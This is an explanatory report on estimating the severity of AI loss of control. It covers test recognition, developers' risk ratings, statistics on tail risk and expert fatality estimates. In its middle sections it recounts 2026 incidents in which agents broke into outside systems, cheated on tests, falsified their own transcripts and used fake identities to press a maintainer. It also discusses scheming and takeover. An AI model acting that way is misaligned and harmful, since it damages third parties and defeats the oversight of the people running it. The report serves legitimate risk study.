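To test whether the score predicts failures, Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios with 20 variations each. They ran each model in a sealed environment and counted a failure only if the model carried out the risky action and a second AI model, acting as the monitor, missed it. The correlation between a model's score and its average failure rate was 0.84, where 1 is a perfect straight-line relationship. Across individual pairs of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57. Squaring these figures gives the share of the variation that the score accounts for, which is about 71% between models and 32% between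 pairs.

The first figure is uncertain because it is based on only 13 models. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.54 to 0.95, and this interval assumes the models are unrelated, although five belong to the same family. The framework did detect differences that capability alone can't explain. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro have similar capabilities, but Gemini failed more often.

The failures can also be hard to interpret. In at least one scenario, the instructions tell the model to keep a forbidden copy of dangerous code. A model that does so may be following instructions, which is dangerous but provides little evidence about any motive of its own.

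The score can't be converted into a measure of severity without more information, because none of its three factors measures the size of the harm. One scenario tests whether an agent will shut down another program to free up memory, and another tests whether it will search for lethal chemicals when its job is to filter them out. Each undetected case in either scenario counts as one failure. The score isn't a probability either, since no model scored above 0.17 even though Qwen3.5-27B failed in 32% of cases.

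The same gap affects the framework's results on safeguards. Extra training aimed at the weaknesses of Qwen3.5-27B, together with a monitor given information about them, cut its failure rate from 32% to 22%. Failures became less likely, but if the safeguards mostly prevented mild ones, the average severity of a failure would rise even as total harm fell.

### Models that recognise tests

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently from how it would in real use, which is a problem particularly for tests of propensity. Suppose a model shows no dangerous behaviour in 300 tests. If it behaved dangerously 1% of the time, it would have only a 5% chance of this result, so it is reasonable to conclude that the rate is below 1%. But if the model recognised 270 of the tests and behaved well in those for that reason, only the other 30 are informative, and a model with a rate of almost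 10% would also have about a 5% chance of this result.

Someone estimating severity usually doesn't know how many tests the model recognised as tests. Asking the model to identify them doesn't reliably show this, because it may have seen published test questions during training. Uuk and colleagues rated the construct validity of one study that used this method as insufficient for this reason.

A model may also recognise a test without acting on it. Huang and colleagues found an average score of 0.18 for deliberate underperformance, compared with 0.71 for situational awareness. Evaluations can overstate the danger too, if a model treats an implausible crisis as a story and plays the villain.

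For the most worrying kind of system, the uncertainty may be hard to remove. Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) traces how control could be lost if AI companies use AI systems to build their successors. One of its assumptions is that the AI system *schemes*, meaning that it takes covert actions to pursue goals its developer didn't intend. Because such a system tries to hide its intentions, a developer could plausibly deploy one without knowing. The map describes what might follow if the system schemes, and more detailed work on the outcomes is still planned.

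### Tests that have become too easy

Capability tests have a different weakness, which is that models eventually pass them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current set of tasks. A model that completes nearly all the hardest tasks might be barely able to do them, or it might be able to do tasks ten times as long.

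Tests can show that a severe outcome is beyond a model's abilities only while the model still fails them. If a model's time horizon is one hour, it is reasonable to doubt that the model could run a hidden operation that would take a skilled person two months. That argument is much weaker for a model with a horizon of "at least 16 hours", even though no one has seen the model run such an operation.

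*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the Claude developer's report, describes a case of this. Anthropic still rated the risks from automated research "low", but with less confidence, because its best task-based tests could no longer measure further gains in capability.

### How a developer arrives at "very low"

Developers summarise their test results in risk reports and in the system cards they publish with new models. Anthropic's, for example, include a verbal rating of the risk from misalignment, which is when a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend.

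Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of misaligned actions that contribute substantially to later catastrophes. The size of the harm is part of that definition, so "very low" mostly describes how likely a model is to contribute to a catastrophe. It doesn't distinguish a catastrophe that kills a thousand people from one that kills everyone.

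Later documents follow a similar order. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview sets out the threat model and specific pathways to harm before the evidence. This is a sensible way to organise an investigation, but choosing the scenario largely fixes the severity in advance. Further testing can change how likely the scenario seems without changing how bad it would be.

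Many of the risk ratings for individual models rely on comparisons with other models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 states that the model is not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as posing very low alignment risk, and that testing found no new worrying alignment properties. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 also rates the risk as "very low", though higher than for earlier Sonnet models.

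Comparing a new model with an earlier one saves work and is reasonable if the earlier rating was sound. But errors in the first rating carry over to the next, and small increases in risk can accumulate. If each of five successive models were 20% riskier than the one before, the last would be about two and a half times as risky as the original model, though no single comparison would look alarming. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* (2026), a critique of another system card, objects to basing ratings on earlier ones in this way. It also argues that the card is more reassuring than its evidence justifies, because some tests may not measure what they are meant to, the model may recognise when it is being tested, and the AI models that judge its behaviour are very similar to it. The critique doesn't claim that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

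According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low" in August 2026, citing recent cybersecurity incidents. The blog post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* explains the reasoning in that month's risk report. Anthropic defines the quantity of interest as the expected total catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour by the models it covers, and considers eight pathways, including sabotage of safety research, escape onto outside computers, and interference in government decisions.

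In principle, an expected harm includes severity. The argument breaks it down into, roughly, whether a given kind of misalignment exists, how much harm it would do, and whether people would stop it in time. Most of the answers are words such as "low" or "somewhat low". For misalignment that is unknown and affects a model's behaviour everywhere, the post lists one answer, apparently the one about the amount of harm, as "not mentioned". The argument in that case relies on such misalignment being very unlikely.

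An example with invented numbers shows why the missing answer matters. If there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the misalignment exists and a 1-in-10 chance that nobody stops it, the combined probability is 1 in 10,000, which someone could call "very low." The expected harm would be $3 million if the resulting harm were $30 billion, but $55 billion if it were $550 trillion.

The answers also depend on each other. According to the post, the central claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong *covert capabilities*, meaning the ability to deliberately undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Several other claims use the absence of observed misconduct as evidence that little or none occurred. If the central claim is wrong, they all lose much of their support.

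Outside reviewers with access to non-public material can still disagree with such ratings. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report rated the catastrophic risk from automated research "very low". METR, which had such access, concluded in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this rating. METR was judging the report's argument, so the risk could still have been very low.

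### Lowering the upper bound

Evaluations are most useful for severity when they show that a model can't do something on which the worst outcomes depend. If every route to the worst outcome class requires a particular step, then q can't be higher than the probability of that step:

q ≤ P(the step succeeds | a loss of control has occurred)

Suppose every route to extinction requires a system to keep itself running for months without its developer's help. If there is at most a 2% chance that a system could do this, then q is at most 2%, whatever the probabilities of the other steps. This argument works even if the steps are closely linked, unlike one that multiplies their probabilities together.

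Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* (2025) also uses evidence about capability. It finds that this evidence gives strong reassurance against harms that require long, highly reliable work without detection, and less reassurance against harms from a single action. An operation with ten steps that each succeed half the time works only about once in 1,000 attempts, if no failed step can be retried. Long operations also give people more chances to detect them. If monitoring has a 20% chance of catching any one suspicious action, it has almost a 99% chance of catching at least one of 20 independent actions.

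A bound like this can fail. The step may not be necessary, because a system might persuade people to keep it running or reach the same outcome by a route nobody thought of. The test may miss some of what the model can do, particularly if its users later add better tools. And a result for one attempt doesn't apply to many. A system with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 99% chance of succeeding at least once in 500 independent attempts, so an estimator needs to know how many copies and retries the bound allows for.

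The size of the bound also matters, because in the calculation with two outcome classes, the worst class contributes more than half of the mean unless q is below about 1 in 18,000. To support a bound that low at 95% confidence by counting failures alone, researchers would need about 54,000 independent and realistic attempts without a success. They would have a much stronger argument, and need far fewer trials, if the model failed at tasks far easier than the necessary step. For example, if it can't keep a simple website running for a day, they have good reason to doubt that it could maintain a hidden network for a year.

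Any such bound applies only to one generation of models and the access they have now. *Claude Opus 4.8*, a post on thezvi, argues that capabilities are improving faster than the techniques for keeping models aligned, so the risk can keep rising while the lack of a disaster leads people to lower their estimates. An estimator can guard against this by recording which failed test supports the bound and withdrawing the bound when a new model passes that test.

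## Using incidents and near misses as evidence

Researchers try to keep tests of AI models away from other people's systems, but several times in 2026, agents in training or testing acted on real companies, websites and people. Unlike evaluations, these incidents provide evidence of what the agents damaged, who noticed, and how long it took to stop them.

### The incidents of 2026

In the most serious case, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident in August. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had discovered a way to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. About 700 of them joined the attack. They were trying to cheat on a test, and seem to have attacked Hugging Face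 mainly to learn how the test was scored.

The break-in prompted Anthropic to check 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes six runs in which models broke into three outside organisations. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes its own case from the same month in its *Incident Report*. In an earlier case, which became public in September, an OpenAI agent entered a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives a timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament.

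| Case | What happened | Known harm | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test reached the internet and broke into live systems | Agents ran code on 41 production server workers and took four private code repositories and some internal data | Activity fell after many agents' runs ended on 12 July; OpenAI linked the attack to its agents on 20 July |
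| Three organisations, from April | Anthropic models reached the internet through a misconfigured test and broke into real systems | Access to several hundred rows of one company's data; a malicious package ran on 15 outside systems | A software registry removed the package after about an hour; one model stopped by itself; Anthropic found all the cases in July |
| AISI's tests, July | In 10 of 122 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations | AISI found no resulting real-world harm | A human reviewer refused malicious code; AISI stopped all runs within an hour of an alert |
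| Medicare portal, June | An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into the portal | Access to aggregate statistics and internal file names; no evidence of access to patient records | OpenAI found the case in a later review and notified the agency in September |

More cases came to light in the autumn. *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide* (Anderson, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a police website in July. The website's records showed the tip as spam, and it never reached the police. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* describes a wider search by Anthropic that found a fourth case like the three in the table.

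In October about 40 AI agents probed the live website of Epoch AI, a research organisation, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a second-hand account in Russian. The company running them, Trajectory Labs, had given them an impossible task and told them never to stop. When researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents found the real server and went back to it.

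The accounts of these cases mostly describe the harm by the number of rows, files and machines affected. The clearest dollar figure is METR's estimate that its investigation used about $400,000 of credits for running AI models, which OpenAI provided free. That figure excludes the cost of repairing Hugging Face's and OpenAI's systems.

Nothing in the accounts suggests a loss near Stix and colleagues' $1.4 billion threshold, so all these cases would count as Deviations. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact of the Medicare case "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

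Some of this reassurance depends on records that may be incomplete. In the Hugging Face case, the agents researched how to falsify the transcripts of their own actions. METR found successful falsifications, all small, in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. METR also relied heavily on AI agents, which it calls "often-unreliable", because it had so much material to analyse. Many of the other accounts come from the companies whose models caused the incidents, though Anthropic has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation of its own cases.

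### Working one case as a near miss

A near miss is an event that did little harm but could have done much more under slightly different conditions. The AISI case is a good example because AISI names several conditions that limited the damage. An agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project, and created fake identities to press a maintainer to accept it. The harm stayed small for these reasons:

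- The maintainer refused the code.
- A member of the public who was suspicious of the code opened it only in an isolated environment.
- AISI's general security monitoring noticed unusual traffic on 28 July, three days after the behaviour began.
- AISI's staff ended every run within an hour of that alert.

AISI says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

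Suppose the maintainer had accepted the code. To estimate the harm, an analyst needs to know how many systems would have run it, for how long, and how much damage each infection would have done. The package in Anthropic's case ran on 15 systems in about an hour, which gives a starting rate. The other inputs below are invented.

| Change from the starting case | Systems affected | Cost |
|---|---|---|
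| None: 15 systems an hour, removal after one hour, $10,000 per system | 15 | $150,000 |
| Removal after three days | 1,080 | $10.8 million |
| A project 100 times as popular | 1,500 | $15 million |
| $1 million per system | 15 | $15 million |
| All three changes | 108,000 | $108 billion |

No single change raises the cost above $15 million, but all three together multiply the starting figure by 720,000. The same incident can therefore support a claim that little was at stake or that the world narrowly avoided a disaster. If an analyst publishes only the last row, readers can't see the three choices behind it.

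The conditions are also linked, which changing one at a time doesn't capture. A popular project probably has more reviewers, who would be more likely to refuse the code and quicker to remove it, so the last row may combine conditions that rarely occur together. But a more capable agent might both persuade the maintainer and hide the code for longer.

The estimate also depends on the probability that the maintainer would have accepted the code. One refusal is very weak evidence of that probability. Even if maintainers accepted such code 95% of the time, a single attempt would have a 5% chance of being refused.

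Analysts also have to choose which conditions to change. AISI had deliberately switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity and given the agents open internet access. An analyst who imagines the same test with the filters on, as they would be in a public product, might conclude that the attempt would never have happened.

In the Hugging Face case, the most important condition may have been the agents' goal. An employee who worked on Hugging Face's investigation told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". With the same access, which included administrator-level control of one cluster of machines, an agent trying to destroy data could have done much more damage. Estimating how likely such a goal is requires evidence about future systems, which re-examining the incident can't provide.

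### Whether small events reveal the tail

Small incidents are far more common than disasters, so they would be very useful evidence if we could use them to estimate how likely disasters are. We can if harms follow a Pareto distribution, because the same tail exponent, a, governs small and large events. An estimator can calculate the exponent from small events and use it to find the average harm, including harms that nobody has seen.

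Deaths have an upper limit, M, which is the world's population. A *truncated* Pareto distribution keeps the same shape between 1 and M, gives zero probability to anything larger, and rescales the rest so that the probabilities add up to 1. Its mean is

mean = a / (1 − a) × (M¹⁻ᵃ − 1) / (1 − M⁻ᵃ), for a ≠ 1

Suppose 20 events have each killed at least one person and M is 8.2 billion. The standard estimate of a is the number of events divided by the sum of the natural logarithms of their death tolls. If the logarithms add up to 40, the estimate is 20/40 = 0.5. Its standard error is roughly a/√n, or 0.5/√20 ≈ 0.11, so the 95% range for a is about 0.28 to 0.72.

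| Tail exponent | Mean deaths per event |
|---|---|
| 0.28 | 5.4 million |
| 0.50 | 90,600 |
| 0.72 | 1,500 |

The highest mean is about 3,500 times the lowest, and all three exponents are compatible with the same 20 events. This example is only an illustration, because the 2026 cases provide no death counts to put into the formula, and a distribution that starts at one death excludes events that kill nobody.

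The raw average of the 20 death tolls would usually be far too low. If the true value of a is 0.5, the deadliest of 20 events has an even chance of killing fewer than about 860 people, which is less than a hundredth of the true mean. More data would improve the estimate only slowly. With 2,000 events and the same estimate of 0.5 for a, the estimated mean would still range from about 60,000 to 137,000.

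The mean also depends on how the largest events are treated. The calculation in the section on finding the decisive number used the same exponent but counted every event above the limit as killing everybody, which gave a mean about twice as high. We can't tell from observed events which version is right, because the two differ only in the probabilities they give to events that have never happened.

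### Exponents from nuclear accidents and wars

Some fields have enough real disasters to estimate a tail exponent. *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2017) covers the cost of nuclear accidents. *Trends and Fluctuations in the Severity of Interstate Wars* (Clauset, 2018) covers battle deaths. *On the Statistical Properties and Tail Risk of Violent Conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016) covers about 2,000 years of armed conflict.

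| Study | Events | Tail exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Wheatley and colleagues | 175 nuclear incidents and accidents with cost figures | 0.5 to 0.6, for events after 1979 |
| Clauset | 95 wars between states, 1823–2003 | 0.53, with a standard error of 0.07 |
| Cirillo and Taleb | 565 conflicts | Below 1 |

(Clauset's published figure is 1.53 because he uses a different convention, which adds 1 to the exponent used here. He fitted it only to wars with at least about 7,000 battle deaths.)

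All of these exponents are below 1, so the average harm would be infinite without an upper limit. Cirillo and Taleb used the world's population as the limit. They stretched the scale of deaths so that this limit moved to infinity, fitted the tail on the stretched scale, and converted the result back. For large conflicts, their calculated average was well above the average recorded death toll.

In nuclear power, small accidents have been a poor guide to the severity of the largest ones. Chernobyl and Fukushima together cost nearly five times as much as the other 173 events in the data combined. Wheatley and colleagues found that the largest accidents were worse than the pattern of the smaller ones would predict. They call such events "dragon kings" and suggest that a different process takes over once an accident runs out of control. They also found that the median cost of an accident fell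 by a factor of about 3.5 after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, while the tail of the distribution became much heavier. Someone who saw only the ordinary accidents after 1979 would have concluded that severity was falling.

The main dispute about wars is whether the distribution of their severity has changed. Clauset found that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to be a statistically significant change. *Statistical Sightings of Better Angels* (Cunen, Hjort and Nygård, 2020) also analysed 95 interstate wars, but modelled all of them, not only the largest. It found evidence that wars may have become less deadly, with 1950 as the most likely turning point. A year or two of AI incidents can't show that the severity of loss of control follows a stable pattern, since even two centuries of data can't settle that question for wars.

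If we borrow an exponent from one of these fields, the estimate depends on whether a loss of control is more like a war or a recession, and the exponents aren't evidence of which it resembles more. In the formula above, an exponent of 0.5 gives an average of 90,600 deaths, while the lowest exponent that Nordhaus estimated for economic collapses, about 2.3, gives an average of fewer than two.

### Why loss of control may break the pattern

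Extrapolation works best when large events are bigger versions of small ones. Most of the 2026 cases happened because agents kept trying to complete a task after the permitted routes had failed or while they wrongly believed they were in a simulation. Anthropic saw no evidence that a model was pursuing a goal of its own in its three incidents. Many extinction scenarios involve systems that have such goals and hide them. If those scenarios are right, the two kinds of event have different causes, and we could not use even a thousand incidents of the first kind to estimate the exponent of the severity distribution for the second.

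This argument has limits because a more capable agent could do far more damage for the same ordinary reason, such as by pursuing a task through a power grid instead of a software project. The small incidents would then be early examples of the large one. The record so far can't show which kind of cause would lead to the worst outcomes.

The calculation with 20 events also assumes that each event is an independent draw from one unchanging distribution. The 2026 cases break this assumption. Anthropic's three incidents involved three different models, which behaved differently once there were signs that their targets were real. One recognised that the targets were real and carried on, one wrongly concluded that it was still in a simulation, and the newest one stopped.

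Incidents can also cause one another. On 5 July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised an internal service, and by the next day it had blocked the routes they had used. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and agents reached the internet by another route on 8 July. On 19 July, agents running on a different model regained administrator access with material that earlier agents had left behind. In AISI's tests, later agents also found and used accounts that an earlier agent had created. Twenty linked events provide less information than 20 independent ones, so the true uncertainty about the exponent would be even wider than the range calculated above.

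### Frequency, detection and recovery

Incidents can still inform a severity estimate, even if they don't reveal the tail, because they give some idea of how often agents go beyond their instructions. METR has documented 44 cases in which large developers' agents did something their users didn't want, escaped from a test or made up results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* reports that Manifold Security, which sells AI security, counted 59 publicly reported incidents between July 2025 and September 2026, or about four a month.

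None of the 59 cases ended in a worldwide catastrophe. If they were independent and comparable cases of loss of control, the upper bound on q would be about 5%, at 95% confidence. But in the two-class calculation, the worst outcomes contribute more than half of the mean once q exceeds 1 in 18,000, which is far below that bound. The record therefore rules out only very high values of q, and only for systems like those of 2025 and 2026.

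Rates also vary widely with the conditions and with what is counted. Anthropic found break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, about 1 in 23,500. AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs, about 1 in 12. AISI counted a wider range of behaviour, had deliberately allowed internet access, and in some runs had mistakenly made the task appear to have no permitted solution. Neither rate applies to ordinary use, where AISI saw no clear sign of similar activity.

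Detection times are more directly useful for estimating severity, because harm can build up until somebody notices.

| Case | First action | Developer or tester noticed | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's tests | 25 July | 28 July | 3 days |
| Hugging Face break-in | 11 July | 20 July | 9 days |
| Medicare portal | 19 June | By 12 August | Up to 54 days |
| Anthropic's earliest incident | April | 24 July | About 3 months |

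In the near-miss calculation, a delay of 54 days instead of one hour would raise the cost from $150,000 to about $194 million if nothing else changed. These records can replace one of the invented inputs, the length of the delay, with a measured range.

The victims often didn't notice. Hugging Face detected its own break-in, but the two organisations Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not known about theirs. The Philadelphia police learned of the false tip 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. Australia's prime minister said investigators would examine why government systems had missed the Medicare breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

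The delays in the table are probably shorter than is typical, because the table includes only incidents that somebody eventually found. Manifold's data have the same problem, since the median time from the first action to public disclosure was 70 days, and many incidents from the last few months of its count were probably still unpublished. Incident-reporting schemes could reduce this bias.

People can also notice a warning sign without recognising that it is serious. On 27 June, two weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face, a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity by the agents. Staff traced it to the test and advised that stopping the run wasn't necessary. RAND found in 2025 that there were no clear thresholds for when a loss-of-control incident should trigger an emergency response, and this case shows how an early warning can fail to prompt an intervention without one.

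After an alert on 19 July, OpenAI took ten days to shut down a family of models on its own computers. Staff removed 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July they had reported every workload using those models as shut down, but they found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. OpenAI attributes the agents' actions to their attempts to solve the test. A system that was trying to hide its copies on other people's computers would probably take much longer to remove.

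## Asking experts how bad it would be

Neither tests nor incidents have produced a usable value of q, the probability that a loss of control ends in the worst outcome class, so many people turn to expert opinion. Experts have published plenty of probabilities, but most of them are not about q. A percentage for AI disaster can answer any of these questions:

- Will people lose control of AI? The answer is P(L).
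- If they do, how bad will it be? The answer is a severity distribution, which includes q.
- Will a loss of control lead to the worst outcome? The answer is the product, P(L) × q.

Someone who publishes only a 10% probability that loss of control happens and is fatal might think that it is certain to happen but usually survivable, or that it is unlikely but always fatal.

Many of the figures in the news are overall probabilities of disaster. *Will AI kill us all* (2026) collects several. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly at Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50%, with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. The time limits and conditions differ, and none of the figures separates P(L) from q.

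Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, gave separate guesses in 2023: 22% for an AI takeover, 11% for a takeover that kills most people, and 46% for humanity somehow irreversibly messing up its future soon after building powerful AI. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reports an interview in which he mentioned both a 10–20% chance of takeover and roughly a 50% chance of "doom", but only the 50% made the headline. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that in September 2026 he saw a "meaningful risk" of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control very soon. That is mainly a statement about P(L), although "catastrophic" also implies something about severity.

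Analysts can confuse these quantities too. A 2023 entry in an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy gave 5.7% as the probability of an existential catastrophe *given* loss of control. The calculation behind it was

0.26 × 0.35 × 0.63 ≈ 5.7%

The 26% is the chance that AI as capable as people causes a catastrophe, the 35% is the share of such catastrophes that involve loss of control, and the 63% is the chance that a loss-of-control catastrophe is unrecoverable. Multiplying them gives 5.7%, the overall probability of an unrecoverable catastrophe involving loss of control. The 63% is 11 times as high because it assumes that a loss-of-control catastrophe has happened. It is still not q, because it leaves out losses of control that don't become catastrophes.

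### Whether a system in control would kill people

Direct estimates of severity are rarer. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, Ryan Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of all living people would die, and the chance of extinction would be about 25%. He calls the notes "pretty low-effort" and the topic very speculative, but shows how he got the numbers.

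Greenblatt considers three reasons why people might die. Killing them could help the AI win or keep power. They could also die as a side effect if the AI builds industry on such a scale that it boils the oceans or dismantles the biosphere. Or the AI might actively want to kill them, which he thinks is unlikely.

The main reason an AI might spare people is that it would give up very little by doing so. Greenblatt estimates that keeping them alive would probably delay the industrial expansion by less than a month and take well under a billionth of the resources the AI could eventually use. Even slight concern for people, perhaps picked up in training, might therefore be enough for the AI to keep them alive. It might also spare them because other parties would reward it, such as aliens it meets later or partners in *acausal trade*, where two sides that never communicate each act on a prediction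 of what the other would do.

An AI that cared only slightly about people could still let them die. It might be too impatient to accept the delay of keeping them alive, it might be in an industrial race with other AIs, or it might never act on such a small priority.

His estimate works roughly like this:

1. There is an 85% chance that the AI has at least a slight motive to keep people alive, and an 80% chance that a slight motive is enough. Together these give 68%.
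2. Stronger motives, and the possibility that the AI doesn't want to expand quickly, raise this to about 75%. That leaves a 25% chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, including a 15% chance of extinction.
3. An active wish to kill adds about 4 percentage points to the chance of extinction. The takeover itself adds about another 4, which brings the total to roughly 25%.
4. In the other 75% of cases, about 35% of people die on average. Expected deaths are then 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35, or about half of humanity.

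The result depends heavily on the 85% in step 1. One commenter on the post put the chance that the AI would care even a little at no more than 10–15%. The commenter argued that getting an AI to care about people in the right way would require alignment research to go very well, and that if it did, there would be no takeover. Replacing the 85% with 15% lowers the 68% to 12%. The chance that expansion kills a large share of humanity, before the adjustments in step 2, then rises from 32% to 88%.

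*But why would the AI kill us?* adds that an AI has reason not to leave clever opponents alive. Another critic expects about 89% of people to die in a takeover, but thinks an outcome in which about half of humanity dies is unlikely, because people would fight back and the AI would either lose early or kill everyone. The critic compares this to fatal air crashes, which often kill everyone on board but rarely kill about half. The comparison is weak evidence about AI, but it is a good reason to publish the whole distribution and not only the average.

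Christiano's figures also imply that most people die in about half of takeovers (11% / 22%), or slightly more, since his 11% covers only the first ten years after powerful AI. He warned readers to treat his numbers as having half a significant figure. His agreement with Greenblatt is not strong confirmation, because both rely on the idea that an AI might care a little about people.

These are estimates for a takeover, which is a much narrower event than a loss of control. If extinction can only happen through a takeover, then

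q = P(takeover | loss of control) × P(extinction | takeover)

With Greenblatt's 25%, q is 2.5% if one in ten losses of control becomes a takeover, and 0.025% if one in 1,000 does. In the two-class calculation, extinction accounts for more than half of the expected harm as long as at least about 1 in 4,500 losses of control become takeovers. The disagreement about whether an AI would spare people changes q by a factor of perhaps three or four. The share of losses of control that become takeovers could change it by far more, and neither Greenblatt nor Christiano estimates that share.

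### RAND's three routes to extinction

A RAND team asked in 2025 whether an AI that tried to kill everyone could physically succeed. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. The team started from the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it by considering three kinds of disaster.

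| Route | Physical obstacles | Could it cause extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | The world's 12,000-plus warheads can't reach everyone or irradiate all farmland, and would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs | Probably not |
| Engineered pathogens | Communities would isolate themselves, and a disease that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive | Plausibly, with a combination of pathogens and a way to reach the survivors |
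| Heating the planet | Carbon dioxide is too weak, and an AI would have to make a few hundred megatons of stronger greenhouse gases without being stopped | Yes, if it made enough |

According to Vermeer, the AI would also need the goal of causing extinction, control over key physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its actions, and the ability to keep operating without people. The team couldn't rule out extinction because two of the routes are physically possible and someone could plausibly create an AI that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

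This is useful evidence against the view that any hostile AI could easily kill everyone. The probability of meeting any single one of the four requirements is also an upper bound on q, but only if there are no other routes to extinction. In Greenblatt's scenario, an AI that already controls the world could cause extinction through industrial expansion without intending to. Vermeer's statement that none of the scenarios could happen by accident applies to the routes his team examined.

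The study also provides little information about severity below extinction. If a disease killed 99.99% of people, humanity would count as having survived, because a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. The death toll would be almost the same as in extinction.

### What the large surveys asked

AI Impacts, a research group, has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. It published the fourth round in September 2026, using answers collected in December 2024, and the Hungarian news outlet Portfolio describes that round in *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). AI Impacts sent invitations to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading AI venues. About 10% responded, and 1,580 respondents remained after the group removed people invited by mistake.

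The best-known question is how likely future AI advances are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", as quoted in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026). The median answer was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%. When AI Impacts pooled three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

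The answer to this question is an overall probability, not one that assumes people have lost control. It combines extinction with disempowerment, which people could survive. A respondent who gives 10% could believe that extinction has a 9% chance and disempowerment 1%, or the reverse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats failure of control, extinction and permanent disempowerment as separate and says any assessment must specify which outcome it means.

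Another result from the same survey shows how much wording can matter. Respondents gave machines a 50% chance of doing every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when it would be possible to automate every *occupation*, they gave 2098. AI Impacts doesn't know why the dates are 56 years apart. If wording can shift forecasts about technology that much, there is little reason to trust the exact percentages for extinction.

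The results also depend on who is asked. AI Impacts thinks researchers at the leading companies, which publish less than they used to, are probably underrepresented. In a separate survey in February 2026, 59 people attending a meeting on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, but people who attend such meetings are likely to be more worried than most.

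*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) came closer to asking about severity. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. Over three rounds, 272 experts considered 24 types of AI risk and divided probability among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. On average, they gave a 21.5% probability that AI with dangerous capabilities, such as deception and copying itself, would cause catastrophic harm within five years.

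Saeri and colleagues' top level of severity starts at about one million deaths, $100 billion of damage, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. A $100 billion cyberattack and human extinction therefore fall in the same level, though by the prices used earlier they differ by a factor of 5,500. Saeri and colleagues warn that even the thresholds within a level may not be equally severe, since lasting authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Their probabilities describe each type of risk over five years, not what happens after a loss of control, so they can't give a value for q. A survey could use the same method to estimate q if it added a separate level for extinction and asked experts to assume that control has been lost.

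Asking AI models is no substitute for asking more experts. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* asked 241 language models the question from AI Impacts, and warns that their answers are not independent judgements. The answers probably reflect training data that includes published surveys of experts.

### Experts and superforecasters

Expertise in AI doesn't guarantee skill at forecasting. From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that brought together experts on different threats and *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate forecasts over short periods. It defined an AI catastrophe as one that kills more than 10% of people within five years, and extinction as a fall in the population to below 5,000. The median forecasts were:

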